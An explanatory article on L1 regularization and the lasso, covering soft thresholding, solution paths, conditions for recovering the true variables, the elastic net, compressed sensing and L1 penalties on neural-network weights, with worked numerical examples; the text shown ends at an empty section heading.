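# L1 regularization and the lasso: sparsity penalties from statistics to neural networks

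## Why does penalizing absolute values set some coefficients to exactly zero?

L1 regularization keeps a statistical model simple by adding a penalty to the error that the fit minimizes. The penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the model's parameters. It sets many of them to exactly zero, so the fitted model uses only some of the available inputs. The best-known form is the lasso, a version of linear regression that the statistician Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996. Engineers use the same penalty to reconstruct signals from few measurements, and machine-learning researchers apply it to the weights and internal activations of neural networks.

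### Regression and its two older remedies

Linear regression predicts a response, such as the progress of a patient's disease, as a weighted sum of predictors such as age and blood pressure. If y is the list of n observed responses, X is the data matrix with one column per predictor, and β is the list of weights, called coefficients, then the predictions are Xβ. Ordinary least squares finds the β that minimizes the sum of squared differences between y and Xβ.

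There are three common ways to measure how large β is. The L1 norm, ‖β‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The L2 norm, ‖β‖₂, is the square root of the sum of their squares. The L0 count is the number of entries that are not zero.

With many predictors and limited data, least squares tends to overfit. It fits noise in the sample along with the real pattern, so the model matches the existing data better than it will match new data. Choosing predictors by how well they fit can also cause overfitting. *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* (Hesterberg, Choi and colleagues, 2008) gives an example with ten candidate predictors unrelated to the response. An analyst who picks the best-fitting one has about a 40% chance of finding it "significant" at the 5% level.

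In *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, Tibshirani (1996) criticized least squares because its predictions vary too much from sample to sample and a long list of nonzero coefficients is hard to interpret. Each standard remedy addressed part of the problem.

Subset selection discards some predictors and fits the rest by least squares. The resulting model is easy to interpret but unstable, because each predictor is either in or out. A small change in the data can swap one predictor for another, and in a stepwise search that swap may change every later choice. Searching all subsets avoids the greedy choices but takes a lot of computation. Forty predictors have about a trillion subsets, and in 1996 statisticians generally thought the search impractical beyond 30 predictors.

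Ridge regression keeps every predictor and shrinks the coefficients by adding a squared L2 penalty. It minimizes

½‖y − Xβ‖₂² + (λ/2)‖β‖₂²

where λ ≥ 0, the penalty strength, sets how much the penalty counts against the fit. Ridge estimates change smoothly with the data, so they are stable. But they only approach zero as λ grows, and the analyst is left with the whole list.

### The lasso

Tibshirani wanted the readability of subset selection with the stability of ridge regression. The lasso ("least absolute shrinkage and selection operator") replaces the squared L2 penalty with an L1 penalty. In its constrained form it minimizes

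½‖y − Xβ‖₂² subject to ‖β‖₁ ≤ t

and in its penalized form it minimizes

½‖y − Xβ‖₂² + λ‖β‖₁.

The two forms have the same solutions. If β̂ solves the penalized problem for a given λ, it also solves the constrained problem with t = ‖β̂‖₁. A large λ corresponds to a small t, and once t reaches the L1 norm of the least squares solution, the constraint has no effect.

Constants vary between authors, which matters when comparing penalty strengths. Hesterberg and colleagues omit the factor of one half from the squared error, so their penalty strength equals 2λ. The *Linear Models* guide for scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, divides the squared error by 2n, so the strength a user enters equals λ/n. The predictors' units also affect the penalty. A length in metres needs a coefficient a hundred times larger than the same length in centimetres, which makes its penalty a hundred times larger.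 Analysts therefore usually center the predictors and rescale them to a common scale before fitting.

Most of the ideas behind the lasso are older than the lasso itself. Claerbout and Muir (1973), in *Robust Modeling with Erratic Data*, urged geophysicists to minimize absolute errors instead of squared ones, so that a few wild measurements would not ruin a fit. They applied the L1 norm to the errors rather than the coefficients, but this already produced exact zeros. With M unknowns, the best fit usually satisfies M of the equations exactly, so M of the errors are zero. Gauss noted this in 1809. By the 1980s, geophysicists were also applying the L1 norm to the model itself.

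Tibshirani's direct inspiration was Leo Breiman's nonnegative garotte, which multiplies each least squares coefficient by a nonnegative factor and penalizes the sum of the factors. Any faults in the least squares estimates carry over to the garotte, but the lasso doesn't use those estimates. David Donoho and Iain Johnstone had meanwhile been cleaning noisy signals with a shrinkage rule that is equivalent to the lasso in a special case. Scott Chen and colleagues developed the same penalty in signal processing under the name basis pursuit.

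### The slope at zero

The zeros come from the kink in the absolute value function, and one predictor is enough to show it. Suppose the predictor x has unit length, and let b be the inner product of x and y, which is its least squares coefficient. Up to a constant, the lasso then minimizes

½(β − b)² + λ|β|.

Friedman, Hastie and colleagues (2007), in *Pathwise Coordinate Optimization*, solve this by looking at slopes. To the right of zero the slope is β − b + λ, and to the left it is β − b − λ. At zero the slope therefore jumps, from −b − λ to −b + λ. If b lies between −λ and λ, the curve falls until it reaches zero and rises afterwards, so the minimum sits exactly at the kink. If b exceeds λ, the curve is still falling at zero and bottoms out at b − λ. If b is below −λ, the minimum is at b + λ. In one formula,

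β̂ = sign(b) · max(|b| − λ, 0).

This operation is soft thresholding: move a number towards zero by a fixed amount, and set it to zero if it would cross.

Moving a coefficient a small distance ε away from zero improves the fit by about |b|ε and adds λε to the L1 penalty. When |b| is below λ, the added penalty exceeds the improvement however small ε is, so the coefficient stays at zero. The ridge penalty grows by only λε²/2, which is negligible next to |b|ε when ε is small. Unless b is zero, a small enough step therefore improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty, and the ridge coefficient is nonzero.

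When several unit-length predictors are uncorrelated, the problem separates into one such problem per coefficient. Take least squares estimates of 3, −1.5 and 0.4, with λ = 1:

| Method | Rule | Estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | leave unchanged | 3, −1.5, 0.4 |
| Lasso | move 1 towards zero, stopping there | 2, −0.5, 0 |
| Ridge regression | divide by 1 + λ = 2 | 1.5, −0.75, 0.2 |
| Subset selection | keep unchanged if above 1 in size, else drop | 3, −1.5, 0 |
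| Garotte | subtract λ/b, or drop if b² is at most λ | 2.67, −0.83, 0 |

The lasso and subset selection drop the same coefficient but give different values for the ones they keep. The lasso reduced 3 to 2, even though 3 was far above the threshold, because the penalty has the same slope for large and small coefficients. This systematic underestimation of nonzero coefficients is the shrinkage bias of the L1 penalty. Ridge regression is also biased, and in this example it shrinks the largest coefficient more than the lasso does. The garotte shrinks large coefficients less, since λ/b falls as b grows.

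This bias appears in Tibshirani's analysis of eight clinical measures used to predict the level of prostate specific antigen in men awaiting surgery. The lasso and subset selection both kept only cancer volume, seminal vesicle invasion and prostate weight. The coefficients of these three predictors were 0.69, 0.32 and 0.23 in least squares on all eight measures, and 0.56, 0.16 and 0.10 in the lasso. The reductions of 0.13, 0.16 and 0.13 are close to constant, although the predictors are correlated and the simple formula no longer applies exactly. A reduction of 0.13 removed more than half of the coefficient for prostate weight but less than a fifth of the one for cancer volume.

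Ildiko Frank and Jerome Friedman proposed a general family of penalties on |β|^q. When q is above 1, as in ridge regression, the penalty is flat at zero and does not hold coefficients there. When q is below 1, the penalty is steep at zero and produces exact zeros, but the problem is no longer convex, so a search can stop at a local minimum that is not the global one. Subset selection is the limit as q goes to 0. Only q = 1 gives both exact zeros and a convex problem, which is much of the reason for using the L1 norm.

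### The diamond and the prior

The constrained form shows the same fact geometrically. With two coefficients, β₁ and β₂, plotted on perpendicular axes, the points with |β₁| + |β₂| ≤ t fill a diamond. Its corners lie on the axes, where one coefficient is zero. In ridge regression, the region is a disc instead. Curves of equal squared error are ellipses around the least squares estimate, and the solution is the point where a growing ellipse first touches the region.

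Suppose the least squares estimate is (3, 0.4), the predictors are uncorrelated with unit length, and t = 2. The ellipses are then circles, so the solution is the point of the constraint region nearest the estimate. For the diamond, this point is the corner (2, 0), which is also the result of soft thresholding with λ = 1. For a disc of radius 2, it is about (1.98, 0.26). The corner (2, 0) is the nearest point of the diamond for every estimate whose second entry is, in absolute value, at most the first entry minus 2. These estimates fill a wedge of the plane. The disc has no corners, so it gives a zero coefficient only when the estimate already lies on an axis.

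In three dimensions the diamond becomes an octahedron. At its corners, two coefficients are zero, and along its edges, one is. Correlation between the predictors tilts the ellipses, and with more than two predictors, this correlation can give a lasso coefficient the opposite sign from its least squares estimate.

The lasso estimate is also a Bayesian posterior mode, the β with the highest posterior density. This holds if the noise is normal with variance 1 and each coefficient has an independent double-exponential prior, with density proportional to exp(−|β|/τ). The negative log posterior density is then, up to an additive constant, half the squared error plus (1/τ)‖β‖₁, which is the lasso objective with λ = 1/τ. Ridge regression gives the posterior mode when the prior is normal instead.

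As Tibshirani notes, the double-exponential distribution puts more of its mass near zero and in the tails than the normal does, which fits the lasso's tendency to give estimates that are either large or zero. But the double-exponential distribution is continuous, so it gives probability zero to a coefficient being exactly zero. The lasso's exact zeros come from using the posterior mode as the estimate, and an analyst who reported the posterior mean would not get them.

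### Following the whole path

Soft thresholding solves the lasso in one line only when the predictors are uncorrelated. For correlated predictors the slope argument still works, one coefficient at a time. Call y − Xβ the residual, the part of the response not yet explained, and call the inner product of a predictor with the residual their correlation (for centered, unit-length predictors it is proportional to the ordinary one). At a lasso solution:

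- a predictor with a nonzero coefficient has a correlation with the residual of exactly λ in size, with the same sign as the coefficient;
- a predictor with a zero coefficient has a correlation of at most λ in size.

Tibshirani's original algorithm solved the problem by quadratic programming for one value of t at a time. Efron, Hastie and colleagues (2004), in *Least Angle Regression*, showed how to compute the solutions for every t in a single sweep. Least angle regression starts with all coefficients at zero and finds the predictor most correlated with the response. It raises that predictor's coefficient, which lowers its correlation with the residual, until another predictor has an equally large correlation. It then moves the fit in the direction that makes equal angles with both predictors, so that their correlations fall together, until a third predictor ties with them. It continues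 until every predictor is in, ending at the least squares solution.

A path with two predictors is short enough to work by hand. Let x₁ and x₂ have unit length and a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and let their correlations with the response be 3 and 2. While λ is above 3, both coefficients are zero. At λ = 3, x₁ enters. As long as it is alone its coefficient is 3 − λ, and the correlation of x₂ with the residual is 2 − 0.5(3 − λ), or 0.5 + 0.5λ. That equals λ when λ = 1, so x₂ enters there, with the coefficients at (2, 0). Below λ = 1 both correlations must equal λ:

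β₁ + 0.5β₂ = 3 − λ  
0.5β₁ + β₂ = 2 − λ

The solution is β₁ = 8/3 − 2λ/3 and β₂ = 2/3 − 2λ/3. When λ = 0, these are the least squares estimates (8/3, 2/3).

| λ | β₁ | β₂ | Correlation of x₁ with residual | Correlation of x₂ with residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 7/3 | 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 8/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

Forward selection, the greedy stepwise method, would have raised β₁ to 3 before adding x₂, whereas least angle regression raises it only to 2. The value 3 overshoots the final 8/3 because, while x₂ is left out, β₁ includes part of the effect that x₂ explains.

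While the set of active predictors and their signs stay fixed, the lasso conditions are linear equations with λ on the right-hand side, as in the pair above, so the coefficients change linearly with λ. Their slopes change only when a predictor enters or leaves. The whole path is therefore a finite number of straight pieces, and only the corners need to be stored. Ridge paths are curved even for a single predictor, where the estimate is b/(1 + λ).

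Least angle regression differs slightly from the lasso. With three or more predictors, one of its coefficients can shrink to zero and change sign as other predictors enter. At a lasso solution, each nonzero coefficient must have the same sign as its predictor's correlation with the residual. That correlation cannot change sign during a step, so a coefficient that crossed zero would have the wrong sign. The lasso modification stops the step when the coefficient reaches zero, drops that predictor from the active set, and computes a new direction from the rest, though the predictor may re-enter later. Efron and colleagues proved that the modified algorithm produces every lasso solution as long as predictors enter or leave one at a time.

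The main example in "Least Angle Regression" was a study of disease progression over a year in 442 diabetes patients, with 10 predictors: age, sex, body mass index, blood pressure and six blood serum measurements. Body mass index entered the model first, followed by the fifth serum measurement, blood pressure and the third serum measurement. Least angle regression took 10 steps, one per predictor. The lasso took 12, because the third serum measurement dropped out and returned a step later. Hesterberg and colleagues attribute the reversal of its coefficient to a strong negative correlation with the fourth serum measurement.

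Least angle regression drew attention because it saves computation. Forward stagewise fitting, a more gradual version of forward selection, repeatedly finds the predictor most correlated with the residual and changes that predictor's coefficient by a tiny amount. On the diabetes data, it took 6,000 steps to produce almost the same coefficient curves as the lasso. Least angle regression calculates the result of many such steps at once, and its full sequence of steps takes about as much computation as one ordinary least squares fit.

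Coordinate descent, an even simpler method, has since become the usual one. It adjusts one coefficient at a time, holding the others fixed, by soft-thresholding that predictor's correlation with what the other predictors leave unexplained. In the two-predictor example with λ = 0.5, starting from zero, β₁ goes to 2.5, β₂ to 0.25, β₁ to 2.375 and β₂ to 0.3125, converging to (7/3, 1/3). The cycle reaches the true minimum because the L1 penalty is a sum of separate terms, one per coefficient. Wenjiang Fu, a student of Tibshirani's, devised a version in 1997, but Friedman and colleagues found a decade later that it had been largely ignored and admitted that they had never appreciated it themselves.

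The R package glmnet runs coordinate descent over a decreasing sequence of penalty strengths, starting each fit from the previous solution. The standard lasso routine in scikit-learn also uses coordinate descent, and scikit-learn offers least angle regression as an alternative.

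## When does the lasso find the right variables?

Simulations can show whether a method finds the right variables, because the analyst sets the true coefficients. Tibshirani simulated samples of 20 observations with eight predictors, whose true coefficients were 3, 1.5, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0 and 0. Neighbouring predictors had a correlation of 0.5. The lasso selected all three predictors with nonzero coefficients 95.5% of the time, but it selected exactly those three only 2.5% of the time. For best subset selection, which looks for the best-fitting set of each size, the figures were 53.5% and 24%. The lasso rarely missed a true predictor but nearly always added false ones, keeping between five and six predictors on average.

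Whether this is a good result depends on whether the analyst wants accurate predictions, accurate coefficients, or the true support, which is the set of predictors whose true coefficients are nonzero. These goals conflict in the lasso because of its shrinkage bias. A penalty strong enough to remove five false predictors also heavily shrinks the coefficients of the three true ones, which makes the predictions worse. The penalty that gives the best predictions is therefore usually too weak to recover the true support.

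Tibshirani's first three examples compare the methods on prediction. The second has eight equal coefficients of 0.85, and the third has a single nonzero coefficient of 5. The table gives the median squared error of the predictions, excluding noise. The tuned methods used fivefold cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the model to four fifths of the data and tests it on the rest. The last column instead shows the lasso tuned by generalized cross-validation, a formula that estimates prediction error without splitting the data.

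| True coefficients | Least squares | Ridge | Best subset | Garotte | Lasso | Lasso, generalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1.5 and 2 | 2.79 | 3.21 | 2.44 | 2.29 | 2.43 | 1.93 |
| eight of 0.85 | 6.50 | 2.30 | 9.05 | 7.40 | 5.30 | 4.87 |
| one of 5 | 2.89 | 3.53 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.89 | 1.02 |

Ridge regression does best when every predictor has a small effect, and subset selection and the garotte do best when one predictor has a large effect. The lasso suits the case in between, where a few predictors have moderate effects, but its lead there depends on how it is tuned. When it is tuned with the same fivefold cross-validation as the other methods, it only ties with subset selection.

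### Correlated predictors and the elastic net

Suppose two predictors are exact copies of each other. The predictions then depend only on the sum of their coefficients, so (2, 0) and (1, 1) fit equally well. Both also have an L1 norm of 2, so the lasso objective is the same for both and for any split in between. With near-copies the solution is usually unique, but small random variations in the sample determine which predictor gets the weight. This is a problem for a biologist who wants to know which genes matter, since the expression levels of genes in the same pathway often rise and fall together.

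Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, added a squared L2 penalty to the lasso. In the notation used above, their first version minimizes

½‖y − Xβ‖₂² + λ₁‖β‖₁ + (λ₂/2)‖β‖₂².

The squared L2 norm is 4 for (2, 0) and 2 for (1, 1), so the L2 penalty breaks the tie in favour of (1, 1). The L1 penalty still produces exact zeros because of its kink at zero. For predictors that are not identical, Zou and Hastie proved that two coefficients with the same sign differ by at most ‖y‖₂√(2(1 − ρ))/λ₂, where ρ is the correlation between the two predictors. This bound falls to zero as ρ approaches 1.

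The second penalty also removes a limit on how many predictors can be selected. When there are more predictors than observations (p > n), the lasso can select at most n of them, because outside degenerate cases the selected columns are linearly independent, and there cannot be more than n independent columns of length n. Adding the squared penalty is algebraically the same as adding p artificial observations and running the lasso on all n + p, so the elastic net can select every predictor.

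Zou and Hastie called this first version naive because it shrinks the estimates twice. With λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, soft thresholding turns the earlier table's estimates for uncorrelated predictors, 3, −1.5 and 0.4, into 2, −0.5 and 0. The squared penalty then halves these to 1, −0.25 and 0. The final elastic net multiplies the result by 1 + λ₂, which here restores the lasso's estimates. In general, the rescaled elastic net is a lasso with every correlation between predictors divided by 1 + λ₂.

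Zou and Hastie's simulation of grouped predictors had 50 training observations and 40 predictors. Fifteen predictors mattered, in three groups of five near-copies, and the other 25 were noise. The median error was 46.6 for the lasso and 34.5 for the elastic net. The lasso selected a median of 11 predictors, and the elastic net selected 16. Zou and Hastie built this example to suit the elastic net, their own method. In two of their other three simulations, where many predictors had equal effects, ridge regression beat the elastic net.

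They also classified two types of leukaemia from the activity of 7,129 genes. After training on 38 patients, the elastic net made no errors on 34 others. It used 45 genes, whereas the lasso could have selected at most 38. The samples are too small to rank the methods. Two other methods made one error each on the same 34 patients, and both did slightly better than the elastic net in cross-validation on the training set. A classifier with a true error rate of 8% would get all 34 patients right about 6% of the time.

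### Exact recovery without noise

The clearest cases of the L1 norm finding the true support come from compressed sensing, a signal processing technique that recovers a sparse signal from fewer linear measurements than the signal has entries. The problem resembles a noiseless regression with more unknowns than equations, so many signals fit the measurements, and the task is to find the true one.

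Candes, Romberg and Tao (2004), in *Robust Uncertainty Principles*, studied a signal of N entries observed through some of its Fourier coefficients, the strengths of the waves that add up to the signal. Medical scanners often collect data of this kind. In principle, one could search the signals that match the measurements for the one with the smallest L0 count. If N is prime, this recovers any signal with at most half as many nonzero entries as measured frequencies. But the search must cover exponentially many possible supports. Candes and colleagues replaced the L0 count with the L1 norm, which makes the problem convex.

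Any other signal that matches the measurements equals the true signal f plus some nonzero h whose measurements are all zero. Adding h lowers the L1 norm on the support of f by at most the sum of |h| there. Everywhere else f is zero, so adding h raises the norm by the full sum of |h|. If every such h has less than half of its L1 norm on the support, f has the smallest L1 norm of all the signals that match the measurements, so minimizing the norm recovers it. A sparse f has a small support, and when the measured frequencies are random, each such h tends to be too spread out to have half of its norm there.

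Their theorem assumes that the frequencies are chosen at random, with m expected in total. If the number of nonzero entries is at most α·m/log N, L1 minimization recovers the signal exactly with probability at least 1 − O(N^−M). Here M sets how small the chance of failure must be, and α is about 1/(29.6(M + 1)). This constant is very conservative. For N = 1,024 and M = 1, the theorem requires about 410 measurements per nonzero entry. In the experiments, recovery succeeded more than 90% of the time with at least eight measurements per nonzero entry, and more than half the time with at least four.

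The best-known demonstration used a standard tomography test image made of overlapping ellipses. The measurements were Fourier coefficients along 22 radial lines, with 512 samples on each. A common method, which sets the unmeasured coefficients to zero, left severe streaks, but the convex method reconstructed the image exactly. The convex method penalized total variation, which is the sum of the sizes of the differences between neighbouring pixels. These differences are zero except at the edges of the ellipses. An L1 penalty on the pixels themselves would have been unsuitable because most of them are not zero.

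Sparsity alone does not guarantee recovery. Suppose a signal of 10,000 entries has a spike of height 1 at every hundredth position. Its Fourier transform is also a row of evenly spaced spikes and is zero at the other 9,900 frequencies. If only those 9,900 are measured, every measurement is zero and L1 minimization returns the zero signal. No other method could do better from the same data. L1 minimization can also fail where another method might succeed. If the signal is a short block of ones and all the measured frequencies lie in the middle third of the range, the measurements cannot detect a smooth bump under the block. Subtracting a little of that bump lowers the L1 norm, so L1 minimization returns the wrong signal. Choosing the frequencies at random makes such gaps unlikely.

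To handle noisy measurements, Candes, Romberg and Tao (2005), in *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements*, minimized the L1 norm among all signals that match the data to within a noise level ε. They required restricted isometry, meaning that every small set of columns of the measurement matrix behaves almost like a set of perpendicular unit vectors. The L2 distance from the recovered signal to the true one is then at most a constant times ε, and the constant is about 8.8 in a typical case. This bounds the estimation error but doesn't guarantee that the method finds the right variables, because a recovered signal can be close to the true one and still have small nonzero entries in the wrong places.

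### The irrepresentable condition

For the support itself, the lasso needs a condition on how the false predictors correlate with the true ones. Let S be the true support, X_S the columns in it, and sign(β_S) the list of their coefficients' signs. For each false predictor x_j, the irrepresentable condition requires

|x_jᵀX_S(X_SᵀX_S)⁻¹ sign(β_S)| < 1.

A small example shows where it comes from. Let y = x₁ + x₂ with no noise, where x₁ and x₂ have unit length and are uncorrelated. A false predictor x₃ has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them. Suppose the lasso selected exactly x₁ and x₂. Their coefficients would both be 1 − λ, and the residual would be λ(x₁ + x₂). A predictor with a zero coefficient can have a correlation of at most λ with the residual, but the correlation for x₃ would be 0.6λ + 0.6λ = 1.2λ. So no positive λ makes the lasso select exactly x₁ and x₂.

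No positive λ selects exactly the true predictors. The correlations of x₁, x₂ and x₃ with y are 1, 1 and 1.2, so the false predictor, x₃, enters first, at λ = 1.2. The true ones join at λ = 0.7. Below that, β₁ = β₂ = 1 − 10λ/7 and β₃ = 5λ/7, so x₃ leaves only when λ reaches zero. More data would not help, since there is no noise to average out.

The signs of the coefficients matter too. If y were x₁ − x₂, the two contributions to x₃'s correlation would cancel and the lasso would find x₁ and x₂. The condition also gets harder to meet as the number of true predictors grows. Gauraha and Parui (2016), in *Constraints and Conditions*, worked through a case with four uncorrelated true predictors and one false predictor equally correlated with each. That correlation must stay below 1/4, compared with 1/2 for two true predictors.

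Meinshausen and Bühlmann and, separately, Zhao and Yu proved in 2006 that conditions of this kind are sufficient and essentially necessary for the lasso to select the true support. *On the conditions used to prove oracle results for the Lasso* (van de Geer and Bühlmann, 2009) describes these results. The true coefficients must also be large enough that shrinkage doesn't reduce their estimates to zero.

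Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, worked out how many observations this takes. For independent Gaussian predictors, p in total and s in the true support, the threshold is

n ≈ 2s log(p − s) + s + 1.

As the problem grows, the probability of finding the true support goes to one if the number of observations is above the threshold, given a suitable λ and large enough coefficients, and to zero if it is below. With p = 1,000 and s = 10, the formula gives a threshold of about 149 observations. With a million predictors and the same ten true ones, it gives about 287, so adding many false candidates requires relatively few extra observations when they are independent. In Wainwright's simulations with 128 to 512 predictors, the success rate climbed steeply near the predicted threshold.

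Accurate prediction and estimation require weaker conditions than finding the right variables. When p > n, some changes to the coefficients leave the predictions unchanged, so the data cannot rule out every possible error. But with a suitable λ, the L1 norm of the lasso's errors outside the true support is at most three times their L1 norm on it. The restricted eigenvalue condition requires only that errors of this kind noticeably change the predictions. Under this condition, the total error in the coefficients is at most proportional to λs, and the squared prediction error is at most proportional to λ²s. The three-predictor example meets this condition but fails the irrepresentable condition. At λ = 0.07, the lasso's coefficients are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05, which are close to the true values even though the support is wrong. Van de Geer and Bühlmann argue that the lasso works for prediction and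 estimation with a fairly general class of data matrices.

### False discoveries and the adaptive lasso

The lasso can select false predictors even when the predictors are independent, although correlation between them is the usual explanation for such errors. Su, Bogdan and Candès (2015) showed this in *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path*. They simulated 1,010 observations of 1,000 independent predictors, 200 of which had a coefficient of 4, with noise of standard deviation 1. The true predictors should be easy to find in this setting, since ranking all 1,000 by the size of their least squares coefficients puts the 200 true ones on top almost every time. On the lasso path, however, the first false predictor entered after about 32 true ones on average, and by the time all 200 were in, about 15% of the selected predictors were false.

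Su and colleagues traced this to shrinkage. While λ is large, the lasso makes every selected coefficient too small, so parts of many true effects stay in the residual. These leftovers act like noise, and some false predictors correlate with them by chance. Making the true effects larger doesn't help, because the leftovers grow too. Su and colleagues proved that, even without noise, there is a limit on how few false discoveries the lasso can make while finding a given share of the true predictors. This holds when the true predictors make up a fixed fraction of all predictors and the number of observations grows only in proportion to the number of predictors.

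This is consistent with Wainwright's theorem. When the true predictors are a fixed fraction of the total, the theorem requires the number of observations to grow faster than the number of predictors. For 200 true predictors out of 1,000, it requires about 2,875 observations, and the simulation had 1,010, so the lasso should fail here. Su and colleagues also show that the failure starts early on the path, and that it comes from the penalty rather than the data, since least squares ranks the same predictors correctly.

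If shrinkage causes the problem, one solution is to shrink large coefficients less. Hui Zou's 2006 adaptive lasso divides each coefficient's penalty by the size of an initial estimate of that coefficient. With the uncorrelated estimates 3, −1.5 and 0.4 and λ = 1, the thresholds become 0.33, 0.67 and 2.5. The resulting coefficients are 2.67, −0.83 and 0, the same as the garotte's in the earlier table. In the three-predictor example, least squares gives x₃ a coefficient of zero, so its penalty becomes infinite and the adaptive lasso drops it. The result depends on the initial estimates, a weakness Tibshirani also saw in the garotte. Least squares has no unique solution when p > n, so the analyst needs another starting point, such as ridge regression, and a poor one can make the adaptive lasso drop a true predictor.

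### The return of best subset selection

A more direct way to avoid shrinkage is to return to the L0 count. In *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens*, Bertsimas, King and Mazumder (2015) challenged the old belief that searching all subsets is impractical beyond about 30 predictors. They wrote the search as a mixed integer optimization problem, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, and noted that solvers for such problems had become about 200 billion times faster between 1990 and 2014. Even if the solver is stopped early, it gives a bound on how far its answer is from the best one. In their experiments, best subset selection beat the lasso at finding sparse models that predict well.

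In *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (2017), Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani objected to the high signal-to-noise ratios that Bertsimas and colleagues had used in that comparison, which ranged from about 2 to 10. The signal-to-noise ratio is the variance of the true signal divided by the variance of the noise. At a ratio of 6, a perfect model explains 86% of the variance in the response, which Hastie and colleagues called "unheard of" in practice. They considered 20%, or a ratio of 0.25, more typical of noisy observational data.

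Across signal-to-noise ratios from 0.05 to 6, the lasso predicted better when the noise was high, and best subset selection predicted better when it was low. In one setting with 500 observations and 100 predictors, best subset selection overtook the lasso at a ratio of about 0.42. With 1,000 predictors and at most 100 observations, it often did worse than the lasso at every ratio. This may be partly because Hastie and colleagues limited the solver to three minutes per subset size. Even with that limit, fitting the full set of subset sizes took about two hours, compared with about a hundredth of a second for the lasso.

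The relaxed lasso performed best overall. It uses the lasso to choose the predictors, then partly undoes the shrinkage by averaging the lasso's coefficients with least squares coefficients fitted to the chosen predictors alone. For example, if the lasso gives 2, −0.5 and 0, and least squares on the first two predictors gives 3 and −1.5, an equal mix is 2.5, −1 and 0. The weights were chosen using validation data. This method eases the conflict in Tibshirani's first simulation, because the analyst can use a strong penalty to remove predictors without accepting heavy shrinkage of the rest. Except at high noise, the relaxed lasso's models were as sparse as those of best subset selection.

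Hastie and colleagues measured prediction, and noted that a measure of support recovery might give different results. *Subset Selection with Shrinkage* (2017) argues that the relaxed lasso shares the lasso's weakness at selection because it can only choose among supports on the lasso path. In the three-predictor example, the false x₃ enters the path first and stays there, so the true pair never appears as a support. Once all three predictors are in, complete unshrinking does bring x₃'s coefficient to zero, but only because the example has no noise. With even a little noise, least squares on all three would almost never give an exact zero. A search over all pairs finds the true one directly, because x₁ and x₂ fit perfectly. The paper proposes keeping the subset search and adding shrinkage to it, which helps when the noise is high.

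*A Discussion on Practical Considerations with Sparse Regression Methodologies* (2020) compares the published studies, including one on variable selection in which the lasso had the highest false discovery rate of all the methods. For large problems, it suggests using the lasso or the elastic net to shorten the list of candidate variables, then running a subset method on those that remain. This plan relies on the lasso to keep the true predictors in the list, which it did well in Tibshirani's simulation.

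## What does an L1 penalty do to a neural network's weights and activations?

A neural network passes its input through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds the products, and applies a fixed function to the total to produce its activation. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while the activations change with the input. An L1 penalty can apply to the weights or the activations.

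Networks learn by gradient descent. At each step, the training program computes the slope of the loss (the error on the training data) with respect to each weight. It then multiplies that slope by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weight. The usual penalty on weights is weight decay, another name for the squared L2 penalty used in ridge regression.

### Scaling down and subtracting

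Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), in *Regularization for Deep Learning*, a chapter of their textbook, compare what the two penalties do in a single step. Let g be the slope of the loss for a weight w, η the learning rate and λ the penalty strength. The updates are

weight decay: w ← (1 − ηλ)w − ηg  
L1 penalty: w ← w − ηλ·sign(w) − ηg.

At each step, weight decay shrinks a weight in proportion to its size, while the L1 penalty moves it toward zero by a constant amount. If ηλ, the learning rate times the penalty strength, is 0.01 and the loss is flat, a hundred steps of weight decay reduce a weight of 1 to about 0.37, while the L1 penalty reduces it to zero.

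To find where training ends up, the chapter approximates the loss by a quadratic around its unpenalized minimum w*. It also assumes that the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is diagonal, so that the slope for one weight doesn't depend on the others. The L1 solution is then

wᵢ = sign(wᵢ*) · max(|wᵢ*| − λ/Hᵢᵢ, 0).

An L1 penalty soft-thresholds each weight, with a larger threshold where the loss curves less. For a weight with w* = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, a curvature Hᵢᵢ of 1 gives a threshold of 0.1, so the weight shrinks to 0.4. A curvature of 0.1 gives a threshold of 1, so the weight becomes zero. Weight decay instead multiplies w* by Hᵢᵢ/(Hᵢᵢ + λ), which gives 0.45 and 0.25 in the same two cases.

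For a real network, the formula is only a local approximation. Changing one weight usually changes the slope of the loss with respect to many others, so the Hessian is not diagonal. The loss is also not convex and has many minima. The quadratic describes the loss only near one of them, and a strong penalty may push the weights out of that region.

Penalties can also trap training in a poor minimum. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville describe "dead units", whose incoming and outgoing weights are all very small. While the outgoing weights are near zero, raising the incoming ones barely changes the network's output but increases the penalty. The same is true of raising the outgoing weights while the incoming ones are near zero. The unit can stay dead even if larger weights on both sides would greatly reduce the loss.

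### Steps that stop at zero

Plain gradient descent on an L1 penalty leaves few weights at exactly zero because it steps over the penalty's kink at zero. If the penalty moves a weight by 0.01 per step and the loss is flat, a weight that starts at 0.003 alternates between 0.003 and −0.007. A proximal step avoids this by taking the gradient step for the loss alone and then soft-thresholding the result by 0.01, which sets the weight of 0.003 to zero. The weight stays there as long as the slope of the loss is at most λ in size. This is the lasso's condition for a zero coefficient, with the slope replacing the correlation with the residual.

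In the course handout *L2 and L1 penalties*, Fleuret trained a small image network with such steps on 1,000 handwritten digits. Without a penalty, its test error was 6.4%.

| Penalty strength | Weights at exactly zero | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 3.0% | 6.7% |
| 0.00005 | 10.6% | 6.8% |
| 0.0001 | 30.6% | 12.8% |
| 0.0002 | 61.9% | 10.1% |
| 0.0005 | 93.9% | 51.6% |

The L1 penalty did set weights to exactly zero, but this network's error had roughly doubled by the time a third of the weights were zero. The error then fell at the next penalty strength, which suggests that chance differences between training runs account for some of the pattern.

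### Writing each weight as a product

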